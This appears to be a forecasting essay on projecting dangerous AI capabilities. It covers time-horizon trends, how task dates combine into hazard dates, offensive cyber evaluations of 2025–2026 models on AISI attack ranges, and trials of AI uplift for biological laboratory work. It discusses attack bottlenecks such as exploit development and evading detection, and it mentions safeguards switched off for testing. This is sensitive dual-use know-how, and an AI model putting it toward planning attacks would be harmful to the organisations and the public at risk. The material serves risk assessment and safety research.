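Forecasters can get an earlier date by fitting the trend only to data from 2024 onward, or a later one by using all the data. *METR Time Horizons* reports that restricting the data to models from 2024 and 2025 shortened the doubling time from 7 months to about 3.5, which raises growth over a year from roughly threefold to tenfold.

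The slope of a trend over a short window can be misleading because the window contains few models. METR had low confidence in the 2024–2025 trend in its original study because the trend rested on seven frontier models. The slope also depends on the tasks. When METR changed its task set, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

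*How to game the METR plot* (2025) adds that progress in 2025 took place at horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had just 14 tasks. Many were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises, which developers train for anyway, so a small amount of relevant training could have raised a model's horizon noticeably. The post suggests that the logistic curve may produce the exponential trend almost automatically. A METR employee replied in the comments that other curves give the same trend. He thinks the trend arises because the tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale of length and raw scores rise at a steady rate.

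A forecaster needs to choose the window for a reason that doesn't depend on the date it produces. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of ability clearly accelerated at about the time reasoning models appeared in 2024, so the recent window is the better guide for software and mathematics. Epoch warns that the acceleration may not extend to work that is hard to check automatically, because reinforcement learning gets less usable feedback there. The slower, longer trend deserves more weight for such component tasks. If neither window has a clear advantage, the forecast should include both, with a range that runs from the early part of one window's projection to the late part of the other's.

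### Why success can seem to arrive suddenly

Trends are hardest to project when models score near zero on a test for several generations and then suddenly do well. Wei and colleagues collected dozens of examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results.

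Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from the scoring method. On arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models appeared to improve abruptly with size when only completely correct answers counted. When the researchers measured how far each answer was from the correct one, the improvement was smooth.

Success rates multiply across the digits of an answer as they do across the stages of an attack. If a model's accuracy on each digit of an eight-digit answer rises from 60% to 70%, 80% and then 90%, its share of fully correct answers rises from less than 2% to 6%, 17% and then 43%.

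Later work supports parts of both positions. Ruan and colleagues, who predicted GPT-4's agent scores from weaker models, also found that several supposedly emergent abilities follow a smooth S-shaped curve when plotted against general capability. But Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), found that even with smooth scoring, performance on some tasks is no better than guessing until a model's error in predicting text falls below a certain point. Snell and colleagues, in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), found that training weaker models directly on a task makes the jump appear earlier, which in some cases let them predict it for models with up to four times the computing power.

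The dispute matters less for forecasting than it may seem to. A smooth score can give earlier warning, but it doesn't make the harm gradual, since an exploit that is 90% correct may do nothing. Forecasters should use partial-credit measures wherever they exist, such as the number of stages an agent completes in a simulated network, and keep graded scores instead of converting them to passes and failures. They then need to estimate how partial success translates into full success, because the remaining stages may include the bottleneck.

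When a task can only be scored pass or fail, more attempts make rare successes easier to detect. At a true success rate of 1%, a tester needs about 300 independent attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Training a model on the task, as Snell and colleagues did, may reveal an approaching ability with fewer attempts.

### When a hazard needs every task, or only one

Before combining dates, the forecaster has to decide what success rate counts as having a skill. The date when models reach 50% on each task is usually too early for a hazard with many stages, because the success rates multiply. With five independent tasks, a model needs a success rate of about 87% on each to have a 50% chance of completing all five. On the logistic curve with β at 0.6, a model reaches 87% on a task when its 50% horizon is nine times the task's length. That happens 3.2 doublings after the model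 reaches 50% on the task, or 15 months later at 4.7 months per doubling.

If the hazard requires every task, it arrives with the last of them. If any one task is enough, it arrives with the first. Suppose a forecaster dates two tasks separately, and both forecasts are normal distributions with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If ρ is the correlation between the two dates, the expected dates are:

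- last task: μ + σ√((1 − ρ)/π)
- first task: μ − σ√((1 − ρ)/π)

If each task's date has a mean of 24 months and a standard deviation of 8, and the dates are uncorrelated, the first task is expected at 19.5 months and the last at 28.5. A correlation of 0.7 narrows the gap, moving the dates to 21.5 and 26.5 months. Adding tasks widens it, as the table shows.

| Number of tasks | Last, no correlation | First, no correlation | Last, correlation 0.7 | First, correlation 0.7 |
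|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28.5 months | 19.5 | 26.5 | 21.5 |
| 5 | 33.3 | 14.7 | 29.1 | 18.9 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 11.7 | 30.7 | 17.3 |

If the correlation were 1, all the tasks would arrive together at 24 months. Unevenness therefore delays hazards that need every skill and brings forward those that need only one. A forecaster who averages the task dates will get 24 months in every case and miss both effects.

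The correlation in these formulas is between errors in the forecast dates, not between test scores. Anything that speeds up or slows down progress on all the tasks raises this correlation. For example, if the same doubling time applies to every task's horizon, but it is unclear whether that time is 8 months or 4.7, much of the uncertainty is shared. A correlation of 0.7 means that 70% of the variance in each date comes from such common causes.

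Ignoring the correlation between the tasks' forecast errors most affects the estimated chance of an early surprise, which safety plans often depend on. In the two-task example, each task has a 6.7% chance of being achieved within 12 months. If the errors were independent, the chance of both being achieved by then would be 0.4%. At a correlation of 0.7, it is 2.8%, about six times as high. For a hazard that needs only one of the tasks, the correlation lowers the chance slightly, from 13% to 11%.

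The correlation matters much less when one required task is far behind. If the second task is due at 36 months instead of 24, the expected date for the pair is between 36 and 37 months at either correlation. The forecast then depends almost entirely on the date for the second task, so further work on dating the first would barely improve it.

Most hazards have several routes, each with its own required tasks. The forecaster takes the latest task date within each route, then the earliest of those route dates. Suppose one route needs tasks forecast for months 12 and 40, and a second needs tasks forecast for months 20 and 28. The first route opens at month 40 and the second at month 28, so the hazard is forecast for month 28. To include uncertainty, the forecaster can repeat this calculation thousands of times, each time drawing one overall pace of progress that affects all the tasks and a separate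 error for each task.

Sometimes nobody knows whether all the tasks are required or any one of them is enough. With five tasks and even odds on each possibility, the central date stays at 24 months. The standard deviation rises from 8 months to about 11 if the errors are independent, and to about 9 if their correlation is 0.7. This is the case in which unevenness should widen the forecast without moving its central date. Evidence about whether all the tasks are required would then improve the forecast more than another test score would.

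## Offensive cyber ability, 2025 to 2026

The doubling times of 8 and 4.7 months in the examples above come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before and after their release. It estimated the first in November 2025 and the second in February 2026, and within months new models had improved faster than either estimate predicted. Cyberattack is a good test of the method because forecasters had a measured trend, separate tests of several component tasks, and simulations of whole attacks to compare them with.

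### The measured trend

AISI measures time horizons on a set of self-contained exercises in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a target system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that security experts made timed attempts at more than a third of the tasks. For the rest, AISI relies on experts' estimates of how long the work would take. The horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, with each attempt stopped after 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

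In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated that they had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, made its own estimates of how fast AI's offensive cyber ability is doubling, using METR's method and ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives two doubling times, depending on the starting year.

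| Estimate | Doubling time | Time for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, models since 2019 | 9.8 months | 33 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 27 months |
| Lyptus, models since 2024 | 5.7 months | 19 months |
| AISI, February 2026, models since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 16 months |

Lyptus measured horizons at 50% success, but that probably explains little of the difference, because AISI's November figure was the same at 50% and 80%. The choice of period matters more, as it does for METR's software tasks. Extrapolating from the recent period was more accurate here, but it still underestimated the pace of progress.

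Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 soon afterwards. Both did much better than either AISI trend predicted, but the institute can't tell how much better because its suite has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit.

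Six tasks are too few to estimate a model's horizon precisely. A model that could do 80% of all tasks of that length would have about a one in four chance of being able to do all six. A perfect record therefore doesn't prove that a model has an 80% horizon of eight hours, nor does it rule out one of several days. AISI considers it unclear whether the two models were an isolated break from the earlier trend or the start of a faster one.

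### What the token budget hides

A limit of 2.5 million tokens is low. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests, run with the security firm Irregular, that allowed up to 50 million. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Models needed more than 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of the tasks. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did. A fixed low limit therefore holds back new models most, so a doubling time measured under it is probably too long.

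*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the Lyptus study's findings, reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the researchers reran the tasks it had failed with 2 million tokens, this time allowing 10 million. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that equals ten months of progress. The increase is probably somewhat inflated, because rerunning only the failed tasks corrects for bad luck but not for good luck.

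AISI keeps its 2.5-million-token limit because, without one, the newest models succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon. A constant budget is the right choice for measuring how fast models improve, but to find out what they can already do, testers need to allow at least as much as a real attacker would spend. In AISI's tests, a run with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so few attackers would stop at 2.5 million. Very large budgets may matter less in some other fields, since METR's results suggest that they help less on some software tasks.

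### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

AISI's own suite is close to its ceiling, so the best estimate of the jump comes from combining many tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) pools about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a cyber version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

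If the same lead applied to AISI's time horizons, Mythos Preview's horizon would be about 2.8 times as long as the 4.7-month trend predicted. Epoch's interval gives a range of 1.6 to 6.8 times. This conversion is rough because the two measures use different tests.

Some observers had argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI attributes the disagreement partly to the tests used to compare them, many of which were nearly saturated. Mythos Preview had nearly saturated Cybench, for example, one of the two benchmarks that Murray and colleagues used to link test scores to the stages of an attack. Their curve is of little use for models whose ability exceeds its hardest exercise.

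The other reason is that testers had different versions of the model. Developers save *checkpoints*, or copies of a model at different points in its training. An early checkpoint of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5, while the one that Anthropic gave to its partners in April was much stronger. A forecaster who plots a score against a model's name and announcement date may therefore be plotting the score of a weaker model than the one in use.

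### Finding flaws and exploiting them

To use an unknown flaw, an attacker has to find it and then write an *exploit*, code that uses the flaw to make a system do something it shouldn't. Most tests in Epoch's cyber index measure exploit writing, and Mythos Preview made a clear jump in that skill.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares Mythos Preview with Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, at developing exploits. A month earlier, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 had a success rate near 0% at developing exploits without help. On one set of flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 in the same experiment.

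Two harder tests that appeared after the announcement confirmed the gap. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks within two hours, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws in a widely used browser component and gives credit for 16 intermediate steps. All the models tested could trigger the flaws, but only Opus 4.6 and later models made any progress towards exploiting them. Only Mythos Preview managed to run code of its choice, on 21 of the 41. Anthropic ran its own models in both tests, although ExploitBench's designers checked the results.

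The evidence on finding flaws is much harder to interpret. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded across 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But the rise coincided with Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview and up to $100 million in credits to secure their software. Much more searching would turn up more flaws even if the model were no better at finding them.

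Epoch AI also cites two signs that earlier models were already good at finding software flaws. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large codebase. The maintainers of curl, a code library, had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. However, curl has been heavily audited, so it may have few flaws left for any tool to find.

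There is also no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so a jump in this ability could have gone unmeasured. Epoch concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. Both save people a good deal of time.

Exploit development had been the bottleneck. Its success rate was close to zero, so better flaw-finding would have added little to the chance of a complete attack, while a jump in exploit development could raise that chance sharply.

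The change matters most to novices, who have no colleagues to write exploits for them. According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for a certain kind of exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports a similar change with publicly available models. In its studies with human participants, even fairly technical users could not complete some hacking exercises with 2025 chatbots. Today's coding agents make those exercises broadly accessible. RAND adds that tests of attack alone don't measure any help AI gives defenders.

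### Whole attacks on simulated networks

AISI also builds cyber ranges to test whether a model can chain together tasks it can do in separate exercises. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimated in April would take a person about 20 hours. Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

Models made steady progress on the cyber attack scenario The Last Ones long before any of them completed it. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that the average number of steps completed with 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that, with the larger budget, Opus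 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview averaged 22. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. A forecaster who counted only completed attacks would have seen no progress until April 2026 and missed the warning from 18 months of rising step counts.

AISI then tested a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which The Decoder identifies as the one given to partners. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which the first version had never finished, in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, two models that both succeed about half the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of comparisons by chance. The pattern across several tests, including those in Epoch's index, is better evidence of a real improvement.

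Even if the improvement was real, it may have been small at each step. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, raising the success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the completion rate from 30% to 60%. A modest amount of further training could produce that gain, so a forecast for a long attack can go out of date even if no new model is released.

Both ranges were easy in important ways, because the attacker started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI responded with a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive research and has stronger security controls and no planted route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol,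 released in July, never solved it.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The range took five months to build, and the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said AISI had expected it to remain a useful test for much longer. On the day of its first results, the two best models could already no longer be distinguished by success rate. They still differed in time and cost, as GPT-6.2 Astra was almost three times as fast as the other model at about 40% of the price. Forecasters can keep projecting time and cost after a test's success rate has reached 100%.

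Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several limits of the result. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test doesn't show which tasks they would carry out in public use. A configuration error gave them more internal access than intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The network was smaller than most companies' and had automated controls but no security team watching. However, AISI describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" and thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. If so, ability rose less abruptly between July and the autumn than the change from no successes to success on every attempt suggests.

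Because no security team was watching, the Zero Energy result doesn't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage on a live network. Avoiding detection could be the bottleneck on any network that people actively monitor.

Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges built on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any in the hardest class.

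Scores on known vulnerabilities may also overstate what a model can do with new ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer vulnerabilities may be harder to exploit, or the model may have seen material about the older ones in training.

### Whether general ability rose as fast

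Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for these skills, which they attribute to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. This fits the "deep" reading of correlated scores. It also fits the "contingent" reading, because Anthropic's focus on coding amounts to training on a closely related skill.

Mythos Preview was also strong in other fields, so general ability rose, but cyber ability seems to have risen faster. For METR's broader software tasks, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4.0 months with it. The model was therefore probably much closer to the existing trend on software tasks than on cyber tasks. This is only moderate evidence, because adding one model can't move a fitted line far, and METR's tasks were near the limit of what they could measure.

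The comparison is even harder for GPT-6 Astra, which improved in many fields at once. OpenAI reported 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 reasoning puzzles and 100% on ExploitBench. All three scores are at or near the maximum, so nobody can tell from them which ability rose most. noze observes that the model came only third on an index of coding agents and led other models most clearly in cyberattack.

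### What three forecasters would have got right

Three hypothetical forecasters are working in early March 2026, a month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The first has only a general index, the second has only AISI's cyber trend, and the third has divided an attack into tasks and has test results for each.

The forecaster with the general index would have correctly predicted, without any cyber tests, that cyber ability would keep rising quickly. But they could not have predicted from the index that it would move ahead of other skills in April, so their forecast dates for cyberattacks would have been too late, probably by some months. They would have done better in the autumn, when GPT-6 Astra's gains were broad, although the index could not have shown which stages of an attack were still difficult.

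The forecaster with the cyber trend would have had a better estimate of the pace, especially after replacing the 8-month doubling time with 4.7 months. Mythos Preview was still about 7 months ahead of that forecast, if Epoch's estimate is right. The trend also came from separate exercises with a low token limit, so it didn't show when a model would be able to complete an entire attack on a network. Forecasts based on the trend kept underestimating progress. According to Thesis9, AISI repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards during 2026 and sees no sign that the acceleration is slowing.

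The third forecaster would have known that exploit development was the bottleneck, because Anthropic had said so in March. The forecaster would have seen that improvement in this one skill would make whole attacks far more likely, and that it deserved the most frequent testing. But they would still have had to guess when the improvement would come, because a success rate near zero has no trend to project. A careless forecaster might have taken the low rate as a reason to expect a long delay. Partial scores could have helped, since Opus 4.6 had begun to make progress on the intermediate steps that ExploitBench measures, but that benchmark did not exist until after Mythos Preview.

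None of the three methods would have predicted April's jump. The decomposition would have come closest to explaining the jump's effects, and would have been most useful combined with the other two. A forecaster could have used the recent cyber trend as the central estimate, allowed for an early jump in exploit development, and counted the steps models completed on the ranges to judge how close they were to a complete attack.

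The same combination produces different forecasts for different targets at the end of 2026. For small, poorly monitored networks, the forecast should move earlier, because models have now shown most of the required skills and the cost of an attempt is falling. For networks with an active security team, the range should be wider and extend later, because Zero Energy did not test whether models can avoid detection. That range should still begin close to the present, because exploit development looked weak in March 2026 and a single new model changed that.

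## Help with biological weapons: written knowledge and laboratory work

An AI system can carry out much of a cyberattack itself, but a person usually has to do the laboratory work for a biological weapon. Models now outscore specialists on written virology tests. Yet in the largest laboratory trial so far, beginners with AI were no more likely to complete the main tasks than those without it. A forecast for this hazard depends on why the two results differ.

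### Written tests

The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Its multiple-choice questions, which include images, cover why an experiment has gone wrong and how to fix it. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and is designed to measure *tacit knowledge*, the practical know-how people normally pick up by working in a laboratory.

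The forecasting essay *AI and Biological Risk* reports that in 2025 expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. The model beat 94% of the experts on questions matched to each expert's field.

Later models are further ahead of experts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, reports that 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61% on a related test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. SecureBio's reference score for experts is 31%, which is above the median for biologists answering questions in their own fields. The top five models were within one percentage point of each other, so the test hardly separates them even though none is near 100%. Beam was also among the best models on the VCT, but its developers used only the questions without images.

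Models can also raise people's scores. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered questions and did computer exercises with or without AI. Across all the tests, AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On the VCT, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for those with only the internet. The score with AI was above the specialists' average of 22.1% but well below o3's score when it worked alone. The comparison with o3 is rough because the studies differ, but it suggests that novices don't make full use of a model's ability, even on written tests.

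### What experts thought the scores would mean

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. It asked them to estimate the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. FRI's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a median expert estimate of 0.3%, which rose to 1.5% when the experts assumed that AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT.

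Most participants expected that to happen after 2030. When FRI and SecureBio tested o3, they found that it had already reached that level on the written test by April 2025, more than five years earlier than most participants had forecast.

The superforecasters gave more weight to practical help than to test scores. According to *AI and Biological Risk*, their median estimate rose only from 0.38% to 0.7% if AI matched the virologists' test scores. It rose to 3% in a scenario that combined several abilities, including helping 10% of non-experts make an influenza virus. The experts' estimate for the same scenario was 2.3%.

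Forecasters don't seem to have reacted as the survey implied they would once models passed the test. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later FRI survey of a different panel of 77 people. That panel's median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%. The two panels may have had different views, but there is no sign of the fivefold rise that the first panel forecast if models passed the test.

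### The large laboratory trial

The second panel's question was more practical, because the nonprofit Active Site had been testing whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Earlier laboratory trials were rare, and most were short or had no more than ten participants.

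Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus AI. The second group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 available for the last two weeks.

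The participants worked alone on five tasks that represent parts of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them a goal for each task but no instructions. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | p-value |
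|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The p-value is the chance of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks, so the main comparison is very imprecise. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

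The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without, a ratio of 2.15. The trial clearly rules out a success rate near 40% for these novices and models. But a ratio of 2.15 is still inside the interval, so AI could have doubled a very low success rate without the trial detecting it. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

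More detailed measures favour AI. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. People with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Combining all five tasks, the researchers estimate that AI would make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. It is still useful for forecasting because the interval makes a very large average effect unlikely for mid-2025 models.

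The trial surprised most forecasters. Parry and colleagues compare the predictions with the results.

| Group | Predicted success with AI | Predicted success without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| All 77 respondents | 27% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Specialists may have forgotten how hard the work is for beginners. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of epidemic risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

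### Whether hands-on skill was the bottleneck

The simplest explanation of these results is that written tests and laboratory work involve different component tasks. If so, models had plenty of knowledge but could not supply the tacit knowledge that novices lacked, so benchmark scores overstated the danger. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had already described the evidence for AI-related biological risk as early-stage and often speculative.

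The participants' views support this reading. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because techniques are easier to copy from a demonstration than from text. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it increasingly believed it would have helped.

However, researchers misjudged which tasks would be hard. More than half the participants managed cell culture without AI, though researchers had expected it to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. The participants did much worse at molecular cloning, which includes planning that a computer can do.

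*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examined that task using the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 got far enough to request materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 completed the task, so it looked as though 44 people had known what to do but failed at the lab work.

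According to the notebooks, however, 27 people had used the wrong materials in their last attempts, and four others had used the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The models had often given incorrect advice on a problem that required no physical skill.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written prompts. As a rough estimate of the possible effect, if all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. If nothing else changed, success at all three core tasks would also roughly double, from about 5% to 10%. These estimates are probably too high, because people who planned well may also have been better at laboratory work.

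The reanalysis weakens the case that hands-on work is the only bottleneck, but does not rule it out. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 17 still failed. The trial also provided an equipped laboratory and the necessary materials, and people didn't have to combine the tasks into one project. A real attempt would therefore include obstacles that the trial left out, and a better model might not help anyone overcome them.

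### Whether the trial missed a real effect

The opposite reading is that the trial underestimated AI's help because the models were old, the sample was too small and participants had only four hours of training in using AI. Of those with access to AI, 40% never uploaded an image. A determined person could spend months learning to use a model well, and others could build tools that make it more useful.

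Neither the amount of text that participants exchanged with models nor the number of images they uploaded predicted success at cell culture. Better use might still have helped, since someone who keeps asking the wrong question can use AI a lot without learning much. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

A stronger objection is that the models in the trial are old, and no repeat with 2026 models appears to have been published. After learning the 2025 results, forecasters expected only 7% of the AI group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues report that the middle half of the forecasts for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%. That range is surprisingly narrow, and fixing the planning errors alone might raise the result above it.

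We also learn little from the main trial about people who already have laboratory skills, for whom the model may supply the knowledge they lack. Suppose a novice has a 10% chance of planning a project correctly and a 10% chance of carrying it out, while a trained biologist has a 30% chance of planning it correctly and an 80% chance of carrying it out. If AI raises the chance of a correct plan to 80% for both, the novice's overall chance rises from 1% to 8%, and the biologist's from 24% to 64%.

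AI therefore multiplies the novice's chance of success by eight, but it adds far more percentage points to the biologist's. If the two are equally intent on causing harm, the biologist is the greater concern. There are many more novices than biologists, but almost six times as many novices as biologists would have to try for AI to cause as many extra successes among novices.

### What developers have measured

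Developers have looked more closely at skilled users, mostly through planning exercises instead of laboratory work. Their earlier trials were difficult to interpret. In one for Claude Opus 4, people with the model scored 2.53 times as high as those without it on planning to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic had set the threshold for serious risk at five times. *AI and Biological Risk* points out that the group without the model scored 25%, so five times that would be 125%. No model could have reached the threshold unless the scale went above 100%.

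Anthropic describes more recent tests in its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and safeguards. Biology experts used an earlier version of the model without most safeguards and rated its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert rated it equal to a world-leading specialist. These ratings are opinions about usefulness, and Anthropic ran the exercise itself.

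In another exercise, five teams each had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Each team paired a PhD biologist with an AI expert. The biologists were relevant specialists on two teams and general microbiologists on the other three. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the work would have been impossible without the model.

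This suggests that a capable biologist can use AI to work outside their specialty. It does not show how much AI added, because no team worked without it, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. There were also only five teams.

In the same tests, the model gave overly optimistic plans and sometimes presented guesses as facts. This affects novices most, because users with relevant knowledge were more likely to notice the errors, while others carried them into the next stage. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about the earlier Mythos 5, which it thought could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

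Some evidence suggests that skilled users are relevant in practice. In *Anthropic report*, Gounder (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development. The cases don't establish that the scientists meant harm or that the model made a difference. But a safety assessment that tests only beginners would not cover users like them.

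### The result that would change a forecast most

Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would probably change a forecast more than any new score on a written test. Models outscored the experts on written tests long ago, so a gain of a few more percentage points would add little information. Parry and colleagues found that forecasters would raise their median estimate of epidemic risk from 0.3% to 0.7% if success rates in a new trial were 25% with AI and 5% without it.

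A trial of the same size would probably detect a difference that large, but it would be far too small to detect a rise from 5% to 10%. That would take roughly 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The new trial should therefore also count the steps people complete and check whether each failure came from a bad plan or poor technique. The forecast for novices should move later if current models have removed the planning errors but people still fail at the bench, and much earlier if people now succeed at both planning and bench work.

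Adding a group of trained biologists would be almost as valuable, because there is so little evidence about them. But a member of the Active Site team, writing for METR (2026), notes that experts are harder to recruit and that success in new research is harder to define. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, so even a good trial covers models that are no longer the best by the time it ends. He recommends running such trials about every six months and using them to check the cheaper tests run in between.

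Better tests of laboratory judgement could partly fill the gap. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks that require models to interpret raw experimental data. Scores on such a test would be more useful than VCT scores if they predicted how much a model helped people in a later trial.

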